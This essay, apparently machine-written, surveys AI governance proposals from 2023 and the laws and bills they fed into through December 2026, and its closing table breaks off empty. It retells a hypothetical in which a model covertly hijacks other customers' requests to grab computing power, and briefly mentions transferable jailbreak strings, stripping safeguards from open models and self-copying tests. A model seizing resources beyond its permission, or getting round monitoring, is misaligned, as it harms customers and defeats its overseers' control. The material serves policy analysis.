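Sociologists and political scientists have a term for groups like this one. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts whose knowledge gives them authority on a matter of policy. Three years before the white paper, *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the idea to people working in AI and listed five conditions that make such a community persuasive:

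- the issue is uncertain and prominent
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them
- there are respected data, and the experts' aims fit with those of existing institutions
- policy is at an early or technical stage
- the experts are credible and more united than their rivals

Most of these conditions held in the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had made AI prominent, governments were only starting to write rules, and the network had people in the companies, in think tanks and in government. The data were weakest, because hardly any tests for dangerous capabilities existed. Raji's complaint to Politico that the other side was "much more coordinated" matches the fifth condition almost exactly.

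Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the forum's research. Members who join companies, universities and policy organisations bring the community's ideas with them.

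This matches the careers of several of the 2023 authors, who had moved between GovAI, the companies and government. But Ahmed and colleagues described how a community produces and spreads its ideas, which doesn't settle whether the ideas are right. Climate scientists also share training, journals and career paths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to argue that, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, it should document its claims and publish its materials so that outsiders can check them.

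By that standard, the network's record in 2023 was mixed. Alstott circulated his licensing plan privately, and only people already in the field had access to many of the policy ideas Abi Olvera had collected. But Anderljung and Leung gave their draft to one of licensing's fiercest opponents before publishing it, and GovAI then invited him to criticise it in public.

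## July to October 2023: papers on open release, cloud computing, incidents and international bodies

Under the white paper's licensing scheme, a regulator could withdraw permission for a model that proved dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues said much less about how a company would switch off a model that thousands of businesses relied on, or what anyone could do about a model that people had already downloaded. A government also might not know who was training a powerful model, or might lack authority in the country where the training took place. Members of the network published four papers on these problems between July and October 2023.

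Most of the authors came from teams that already existed. Google DeepMind staff led the paper on international bodies, and GovAI led the one on open release. Lennart Heim of GovAI wrote about cloud computing with Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School. The paper on correcting models after release came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS took that name in 2023, but it grew out of the Rethink Priorities team that had run the survey on intermediate goals and collected the 443 policy ideas.

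### Switching off a model that people depend on

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, assumed that some models would get through every test before release and still turn out to be dangerous. The authors wanted developers to have options short of a complete shutdown:

| Correction | Examples |
|--|--|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or serve only approved customers |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
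| Remove or weaken a feature | Filter out viral genome sequences, or stop customers training the model further |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model browsing the web |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from the market, cut the power or delete it |

The right choice depends on the danger. A cap on prompts would slow a disinformation campaign but would barely hinder someone who needs only one answer about a pathogen.

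The procedure comes from cybersecurity and has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. One of the paper's scenarios shows why preparation matters. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with pieces of the antiviral problem. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of its answers have nothing to do with what customers asked. An automatic limit on unsatisfactory answers then cuts off most customers, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that there was a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's leader shuts the model down because the company's written plan allows it.

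The scenario also shows how slow an alarm can be. The automatic limit is 3%, but people see only about a tenth of the stray answers because software handles the rest. If the limit applies to all answers, complaints could reach only 1.5% in the first hour. They would take another hour to reach 3%, when the share of stray answers had doubled.

A lower limit would react faster but cause more false alarms. Suppose a real emergency occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and the alarm always detects it but also goes off by mistake in 1% of other hours. The chance that a given alarm is real is

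$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

Staff would soon stop taking such an alarm seriously. O'Brien and his co-authors therefore suggested low thresholds for mild responses, such as filtering, and high ones for a shutdown.

Companies also have strong reasons not to withdraw a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either by then. Withdrawing a model that emergency services rely on could lead to deaths, and a cautious company may lose its customers to a less cautious one. O'Brien and colleagues recommended contracts that permit withdrawal and backup systems for critical customers. They also raised the possibility of companies pooling their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*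 (2024) later included such corrections to deployed models as one layer of a broader scheme.

The main weakness, which the authors stated on the second page, is that hardly any of this works on a model whose parameters, or weights, are public. Such a model can also undermine a closed one. In another of their scenarios, people use a leaked model to work out how to trick a stronger model, hosted on a company's own servers, into describing how to make airborne rabies, and the company has to withdraw the stronger model.

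### Whether to publish the weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They called a model "open-source" if anyone could download its weights and architecture, whatever the licence said, because a criminal would ignore it. Twelve of the 22 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, and none listed an AI company.

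Their main reason was that nobody can take a published model back, and its safeguards are easy to remove. A user could disable the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Misuse would also be cheap. Seger and her co-authors estimated that training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, but using it to answer a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. Researchers had also used open models to find strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

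Openness has usually helped defenders in ordinary software. Attackers often find flaws anyway, and once defenders know about a flaw they can usually fix it completely and send everyone an update. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, tentatively concluded that this may not hold for very capable models. Developers often don't know why a model misbehaves, and their repairs are seldom complete. Users may also decline to install a safety update that removes something they want, such as the ability to make nude images.

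The paper examined three benefits of openness: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. It found that openness did most to help people discover new uses for a model, and less to help outsiders compete at the frontier, because few of them could afford the computing power. A company that publishes a model can also adopt other people's improvements and hire the people who made them, which may strengthen its position.

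The authors suggested ways to get some of these benefits at lower risk. A developer could release a model in stages, or give selected researchers enough access to retrain it and study its internal workings. It could also pay members of the public who report new safety failures, although OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions in an early trial and apparently learned little that its own testers hadn't noticed. Companies could spread control by putting major decisions to citizens' assemblies.

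These substitutes are imperfect because a developer that decides who gets access can favour friendly researchers, and outsiders may not know what to ask for. The authors proposed that an independent body, perhaps Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, make these decisions. That would still not satisfy Jeremy Howard, who wanted people to have the full model without anyone's permission.

The paper's central recommendation, that a developer should keep a model closed if the risks outweigh the benefits, is also hard to apply because the authors didn't specify how much risk was too much. In the main text they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models might be capable enough to pose extreme risks, but in a footnote they declined to predict how risky that generation would be. There are signs of haste too. In one sentence of the introduction, they wrote that severe risks lead to the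 benefits outweighing the costs, when they evidently meant the reverse.

### What an open model adds to the danger

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) published the most influential reply five months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors included Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against licensing, and staff at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. Two authors, Peter Cihon and Stella Biderman, had commented on GovAI's paper before it came out.

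Their objection was that a list of harmful things people could do with an open model doesn't show that publishing it makes the world more dangerous. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, which can be written as

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with the open model}} - R_{\text{without it}}$$

The second term includes everything people could already do with search engines, older software and closed models. If an open model explains facts about a virus that are also on Wikipedia, the difference may be close to zero.

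Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk. A researcher would describe the attacker and the method, then establish the existing risk and the existing defences. The researcher would then give evidence of what the open model adds, work out how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Seger and her co-authors' discussion of cyberattacks, for example, had no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis could still be right, but it wasn't enough to show that open models had increased the danger.

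The method doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and his co-authors found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt open image generators to a particular person and run them on a phone, where no company can stop them. They rated the risk from software that finds security flaws as low, because they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way, and defenders could use the same tools. The proceedings of a 2024 meeting at Columbia University on openness in AI, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), included the six steps.

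This is a strong argument against restricting the open models of 2023, which GovAI's authors hadn't proposed. It is weaker against their actual proposal, because nobody can collect evidence of harm from a model that doesn't exist yet. Waiting for that evidence is reasonable if a government can reverse a bad decision later, but it can't recall published weights. The two papers therefore partly disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledged that their method didn't deal with unknown risks or weigh benefits against harms.

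The low rating for finding security flaws also depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks much less reliable now that GLM-5.3 has attacked Firefox at low cost, although it did so in a researcher's test.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Seger and her co-authors suggested that developers who still wanted to publish a model might do better to build it without the dangerous ability, because safeguards are so easy to remove. Stability AI had already tried this with Stable Diffusion, removing inappropriate images from the training data of later versions.

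Moonshot did something similar for cyberattacks in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

The removal reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 it would otherwise have gained. The reduction was probably this small because much of the skill comes from general ability in coding and reasoning, as Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, and Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep that ability. Someone with enough data and expertise could also retrain the model on attack material. That takes more work than deleting a filter, so the measure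 probably deters some casual misuse, but it is much less likely to stop a capable criminal group. The measure was also voluntary.

### Identity checks for buyers of computing power

A government that wanted to intervene before anyone published a dangerous model would have to know who was training it. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and in 2023 American law didn't require those companies to verify who their customers were. This also left a gap in US export controls, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent the same chip over the internet.

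Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying banking's know-your-customer rule to compute providers. Above a certain amount of compute, the provider would have to identify the customer, including anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company, and find out what the computing was for. It would also have to keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, such as those with strong links to a country of concern. Microsoft had already called for such a scheme.

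The provider wouldn't need to look at the customer's data, because it already counts chip-hours for the bill. If $H$ is the number of chip-hours and $r$ the number of useful operations a chip performs each second, the compute is

$$C = 3600 \times H \times r$$

For the A100 chips in the earlier examples, with $r = 1.2 \times 10^{14}$, the white paper's figure of $10^{26}$ FLOP is about 230 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a lower threshold, around the compute used for GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly. They also proposed warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold.

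Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, which they thought would take business from American companies and encourage China to build its own. A cloud company can cut off a customer's access to chips at any time, which a seller can't do after exporting them.

The easiest way around the scheme is to split an order. If a customer divided its work equally among three providers, each would see only a third of the total, too little to trigger even the first warning. Splitting is expensive because large training runs work best on a single, tightly connected cluster, but falling costs or better methods could make it practical. Providers could compare customer lists to detect it, although antitrust law might prevent this. Customers could also use shell companies or move to a country without such checks. The rule also wouldn't cover companies that train on their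 own chips unless the government extended it.

The history of banking also suggests that companies may ignore a reporting rule if regulators don't enforce it. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators hardly enforced the duty to report large cash transactions, and most banks ignored it. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

The White House adopted a similar idea within weeks, probably too soon for the paper to have been the cause. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined these reports with identity checks on foreign account holders. President Trump had ordered the checks in January 2021, and Egan and Heim had recommended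 building on them. The proposed rule was narrower than their scheme, which would have covered domestic customers too.

The department still hadn't finalised the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. Trump's own 2021 order stayed in place, so the government kept its authority to require identity checks but lost the instruction to collect reports on AI training.

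### Four possible international bodies

Egan and Heim expected an American scheme to lose much of its force over time unless other countries joined. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had considered that wider problem in July. A model built in one country can cause harm in another, and a government may hesitate to regulate its own companies if it thinks a rival country won't. The paper described four bodies that might help:

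| Body | Task | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|--|--|--|--|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency | Standards take years, and states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It could spread dangerous models |
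| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access to their models |

A recent IPCC climate assessment drew on 14,000 papers and had 234 authors from 66 countries. In 2023 there was still far less research on the dangers of advanced AI, so a commission might have had to arrange for new studies before it could summarise the evidence.

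The Governance Organization was the most ambitious proposal, because it might inspect data centres. Ho and colleagues suggested that countries could refuse to import AI from places that didn't meet its standards, much as they can close their airspace to flights from countries without aviation certification. This gives countries that want to sell AI abroad a reason to join, but it gives much less reason to governments that want AI for their armed forces, the ones other countries would most want to inspect.

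Falling training costs also make inspection harder, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor had raised about licensing. The paper cited estimates that costs fall roughly tenfold every two years, which would bring a $100 million training run down to $1 million in four. Ho and his co-authors thought a Collaborative might then help by giving defenders early access to advanced models, so they could repair software and detect attacks. But a model good enough for that work would also be very useful to an attacker.

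The authors didn't claim that the four bodies they described were the best arrangement, or decide whether governments should create new organisations or adapt old ones. That makes the paper a better guide to the options than to what a government should do next. It also had the clearest links to earlier work. Seminar participants had discussed an early version in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and seven of the paper's 11 authors also signed the evaluation paper or the white paper.

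One of those seven, Yoshua Bengio, went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, which does part of the work Ho and his co-authors had in mind for the Commission. Several governments also set up national AI safety institutes, which *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as perhaps the first model of AI governance that different countries adopted in similar form. The institutes study and test models and cooperate through an international network that has no power to inspect data centres.

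## What became of the proposals in law, 2023 to 2026

Parts of the white paper's programme appeared in official documents within four months. Seven companies made safety promises at the White House, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and 28 governments signed a declaration about frontier AI. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws on some of the same subjects. In December 2026 a senator introduced a bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

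It is much harder to say how much of this the papers caused. The best evidence would be an official text that cites one of them, but laws seldom cite research, so a missing citation is little evidence either way. It would also be good evidence if someone who wrote one of the papers had helped draft the text, though people on drafting committees don't always get their way. Similarity between a paper and a law is the weakest evidence, because many people were calling for tests, audits and reporting in 2023, and the companies were already doing some of these things.

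The citations GovAI reports are in advice to lawmakers, not in laws. It says the white paper was cited in Yoshua Bengio's Senate testimony in July 2023, the economist Samuel Hammond's House testimony, and the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio chaired that report and had co-written the evaluation paper, so two of the three citations came from people close to the authors, and Hammond's is the most independent. GovAI also says that policymakers in the EU and Britain widely shared the results of its expert survey, but this does not show that officials used them.

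### Promises at the White House

On 21 July 2023, fifteen days after the white paper appeared, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments. They promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team new models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased parameters from theft, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Several promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

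The companies' commitments overlap considerably with the 2023 papers. For example, the companies agreed to test whether a model could copy itself, a danger Shevlane and colleagues had called self-proliferation. But the overlap doesn't show that the papers influenced the commitments. The White House had been talking to the companies since at least May, and some of them were already running such tests. Several also employed people who had co-written the papers, so similar ideas could have reached the White House without anyone there reading the papers.

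The companies said the commitments would last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. Nobody had the power to punish a company that broke a commitment.

The Frontier Model Forum, which four of the seven companies founded five days later, had no such power either. It was set up to share safety research and work out good practice, which was roughly the first stage of the white paper's route from company practice to standards to law. It still exists, and GovAI lists it among the employers of people from its 2025 fellowships. As with the White House commitments, the evidence that the paper influenced the Forum is that the Forum's work resembles what the paper proposed and that some of the paper's authors worked at the founding companies.

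### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made reporting compulsory for the first time. A developer that trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or planned to, had to report this to the federal government, describe how it would protect the model from theft, and hand over its red-teaming results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was $10^{23}$ operations.

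The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters, with a theoretical capacity of at least $10^{20}$ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 12 \text{ days}$$

Real training runs get much less than full speed out of their chips, so training a model of that size would take several weeks. Even if the chips ran at full speed, the government would learn about the machines before their owner could finish the model.

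This was the white paper's second building block, visibility, with the same number the paper had used as an example. The match may mean that the paper influenced the order, but $10^{26}$ is also the obvious round number for a threshold just above every existing model. Muehlhauser's example in April was about twice that. In January 2024, two of the white paper's authors, Anderljung and Korinek, called the order an important first step and discussed its threshold without claiming credit for it.

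There is better evidence that the wider network influenced the order. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had played a key role in writing it. That doesn't show that the reporting rule came from the white paper.

The order gave the government information but little new power to act on it. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that it wasn't clear what the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without proper safeguards. They wanted companies to make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that a model's risks were acceptable, which a regulator would probe. They thought the regulator shouldn't have to prove a model unsafe, because the companies knew far more about their models.

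President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Few if any released models had crossed the threshold by then, so the federal duty to report ended at about the time it would have started to have an effect.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after Biden signed his order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They asked developers to test these models and be open about the risks, but the declaration created no legal duties.

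The declaration applied "frontier" to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and also to narrow systems with harmful abilities. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left narrow systems out, so if the drafters worked from the white paper, they reversed one of its main choices.

GovAI was closer to this process than to Biden's order. It says it wrote memos for British officials, lent staff to the department responsible for AI, published advice on what the summit should achieve and spoke at the event. This gave it many opportunities to influence the declaration, but it doesn't show that anyone who wrote the three papers helped draft it. The only evidence that the papers shaped the declaration's text is still the similarity between them.

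The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to the white paper's protocol. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. These promises were also voluntary, and several leading companies have since weakened their promises to pause. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the focus of the international meetings later shifted from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

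The published frameworks have lasted better than the summits' focus on safety. CSIS sees signs of a consensus that frontier model regulation should require companies to write and publish such frameworks. GovAI's staff still advise companies on their design, so the group has some influence over what companies must now publish by law.

### Europe's lower threshold and its code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Anderljung and Korinek cited an estimate that the compute behind notable AI systems was growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the time between crossing the European threshold and crossing the American one is

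$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 4.2} \approx 1.6 \text{ years}$$

The difference mattered at the time because $10^{25}$ was roughly what the most powerful models of 2023 had used. The EU was therefore regulating models that already existed, whereas Biden's order and the white paper aimed at the next generation.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite its size, and the European Commission can add a smaller model to the category. The duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fining companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

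The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe a first tier of basic requirements for every provider of a general-purpose model and a second tier of safety and security requirements for providers whose models pose systemic risk.

A company in the upper tier that follows the code writes a safety framework and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. It updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, whereas the white paper had suggested reassessing models about every three months. The code also tells companies not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the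 authorities. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The code is the clearest case in which people who wrote the 2023 papers helped draft the rules. Markus Anderljung, the white paper's first author, helped draft it as a vice-chair, and Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* says the code drew on its researchers' work and expertise. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners also commented on successive drafts, so any given clause may have come from one of them.

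The evidence is weaker for the Act itself. GovAI says that the final negotiations referred to its paper on open release (Seger and colleagues), which is separate from the white paper. The Act's threshold is similar in kind to the one the white paper suggested, but the number is different.

The EU didn't adopt licensing. A developer must tell the Commission about its model but doesn't need permission to release it. The Commission can later order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which is closer to the supervisory authority the white paper proposed than to its licence.

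### California's veto and its second attempt

The first American bill to put much of the 2023 agenda into law was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The white paper had mentioned both figures, although Wiener could have taken the first from Biden's order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year and report incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers. It required large computing providers to identify certain customers, much as Egan and Heim had proposed.

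SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the state's attorney general sue those that did, but it did not require a licence. OpenAI opposed the bill. Bengio, a co-author of the evaluation paper, supported it, but his support does not show that he or the paper shaped the text.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended transparency, incident reporting, outside assessment and whistleblower protections.

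That summer, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. It compared new bills in California, New York and Michigan that would all make large developers publish their safety plans.

Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and kept the $10^{26}$ threshold. Every developer above that threshold must publish information about a new model before its release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits.

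SB 53 mostly enforces promises that companies write for themselves. If a company's framework sets a weak limit and the company respects it, California has little to punish. The white paper called for an outside process to set the standards, and the law falls well short of that.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban resembled the top level of the white paper's four-level protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act that December only with changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California usually allows 15 days, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

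Both state laws count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These thresholds are at least a hundred times lower than those Shevlane and colleagues suggested for extreme risk, but the laws require much less of companies than the 2023 papers proposed.

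The evidence that the papers influenced all three state texts is that the texts resemble them. SB 53 has a more direct source, the report Newsom commissioned, and New York copied much of California's law.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Setting a threshold for models requires deciding which ones are dangerous, which is difficult. To avoid this, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the rules apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The regulator would then examine the company's security, internal use of models and risk management, regardless of which of its models was largest.

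Rules for the whole company fit the problems of 2026 rather well because they would cover how a company runs its models as well as the models themselves. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the danger came from both the model and the way OpenAI was running many agents. A company can also make an existing model far more capable by spending more on running it, without another large training run.

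Rules that apply only above a spending limit might miss a small firm that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, or someone who retrained a published model. The white paper mentioned licensing companies, but most of its proposals were built around models.

Lawmakers have tended to combine the two approaches. California uses compute to decide which developers its law covers and revenue to decide which of them have the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, took this further. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous 36 months:

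| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|--|--|--|
| Frontier developer | Have trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access |

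*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the $10^{26}$ threshold, which addresses one way a developer could stay below it.

The revenue test left a different gap. A company that spent $5 billion building a very powerful model but sold nothing would have stayed in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

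### Government clearance without a licensing law

By the summer of 2026 the federal government was influencing when companies could release their models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces this to April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.

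OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 two weeks after that. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. The administration finished its framework in August but reportedly decided not to publish it.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and firm critic of Trump, infers a licensing system from a handful of decisions. The inference is still reasonable, because a company that has just seen the government remove a rival's models from the market will find it hard to refuse a request to delay its own.

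This arrangement resembles the white paper's deployment licence in its effect, since a company waits for the government before releasing a model. It lacks the published standards and wide consultation that the white paper proposed. The Center for American Progress also worries that officials could abuse their power, for example by favouring a company in which the president's family had invested. The immediate cause of the arrangement was a model that frightened people, and nothing links it to the 2023 papers.

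On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October the administration unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

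Lau and colleagues report that Florida has also asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If the court agreed, one company would be subject to something like the white paper's development licence.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The main federal effort of 2026 began with a June draft that avoided licensing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It covered transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over releases. The draft would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, in law and given it $100 million a year.

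The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The June draft covered whistleblowers, but none of the bill's nine sections does. The bill added a provision under which the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

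The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Anderljung and Korinek had warned against this arrangement, in which a company may go ahead until the government shows that its model is dangerous. But it protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and that protection matters more after the events of that summer.

The bill also tried to define how safe is safe enough, a question the 2023 papers left open. The outside verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If $B$ is the benefit, $L$ the loss in a catastrophe and $p$ its probability, one simple reading of this test is

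$$B > pL \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{B}{L}$$

A model worth $100 billion to the public would then pass the test even with almost a 10% chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Few people would accept that risk from a power station. A regulator could read the test more strictly, but its wording allows more danger from more useful models.

The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Its summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

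Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The bill comes closer than any other official text to the deployment licence proposed in 2023. But Hashim and colleagues describe it as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, and that practice is a much closer source than a paper from three years earlier. Sam Altman, two senators and RAND had also proposed licences in 2023. The only evidence that the white paper influenced Schiff's bill is therefore the resemblance between them, and the same is true of the other two.

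The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented it as a minimum that states could add to. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that looked unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

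The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The white paper had listed a limit on large jumps in capability only as a possible later rule. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as power to ban fully automated AI research. The 2023 papers proposed nothing that specific.

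None of the three is close to becoming law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills in September, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would apply 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately.

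By December 2026, the main proposals of 2023 had fared as follows:

| Proposal in 2023 | Texts that took it up | Position in December 2026 |
|--|--|--|
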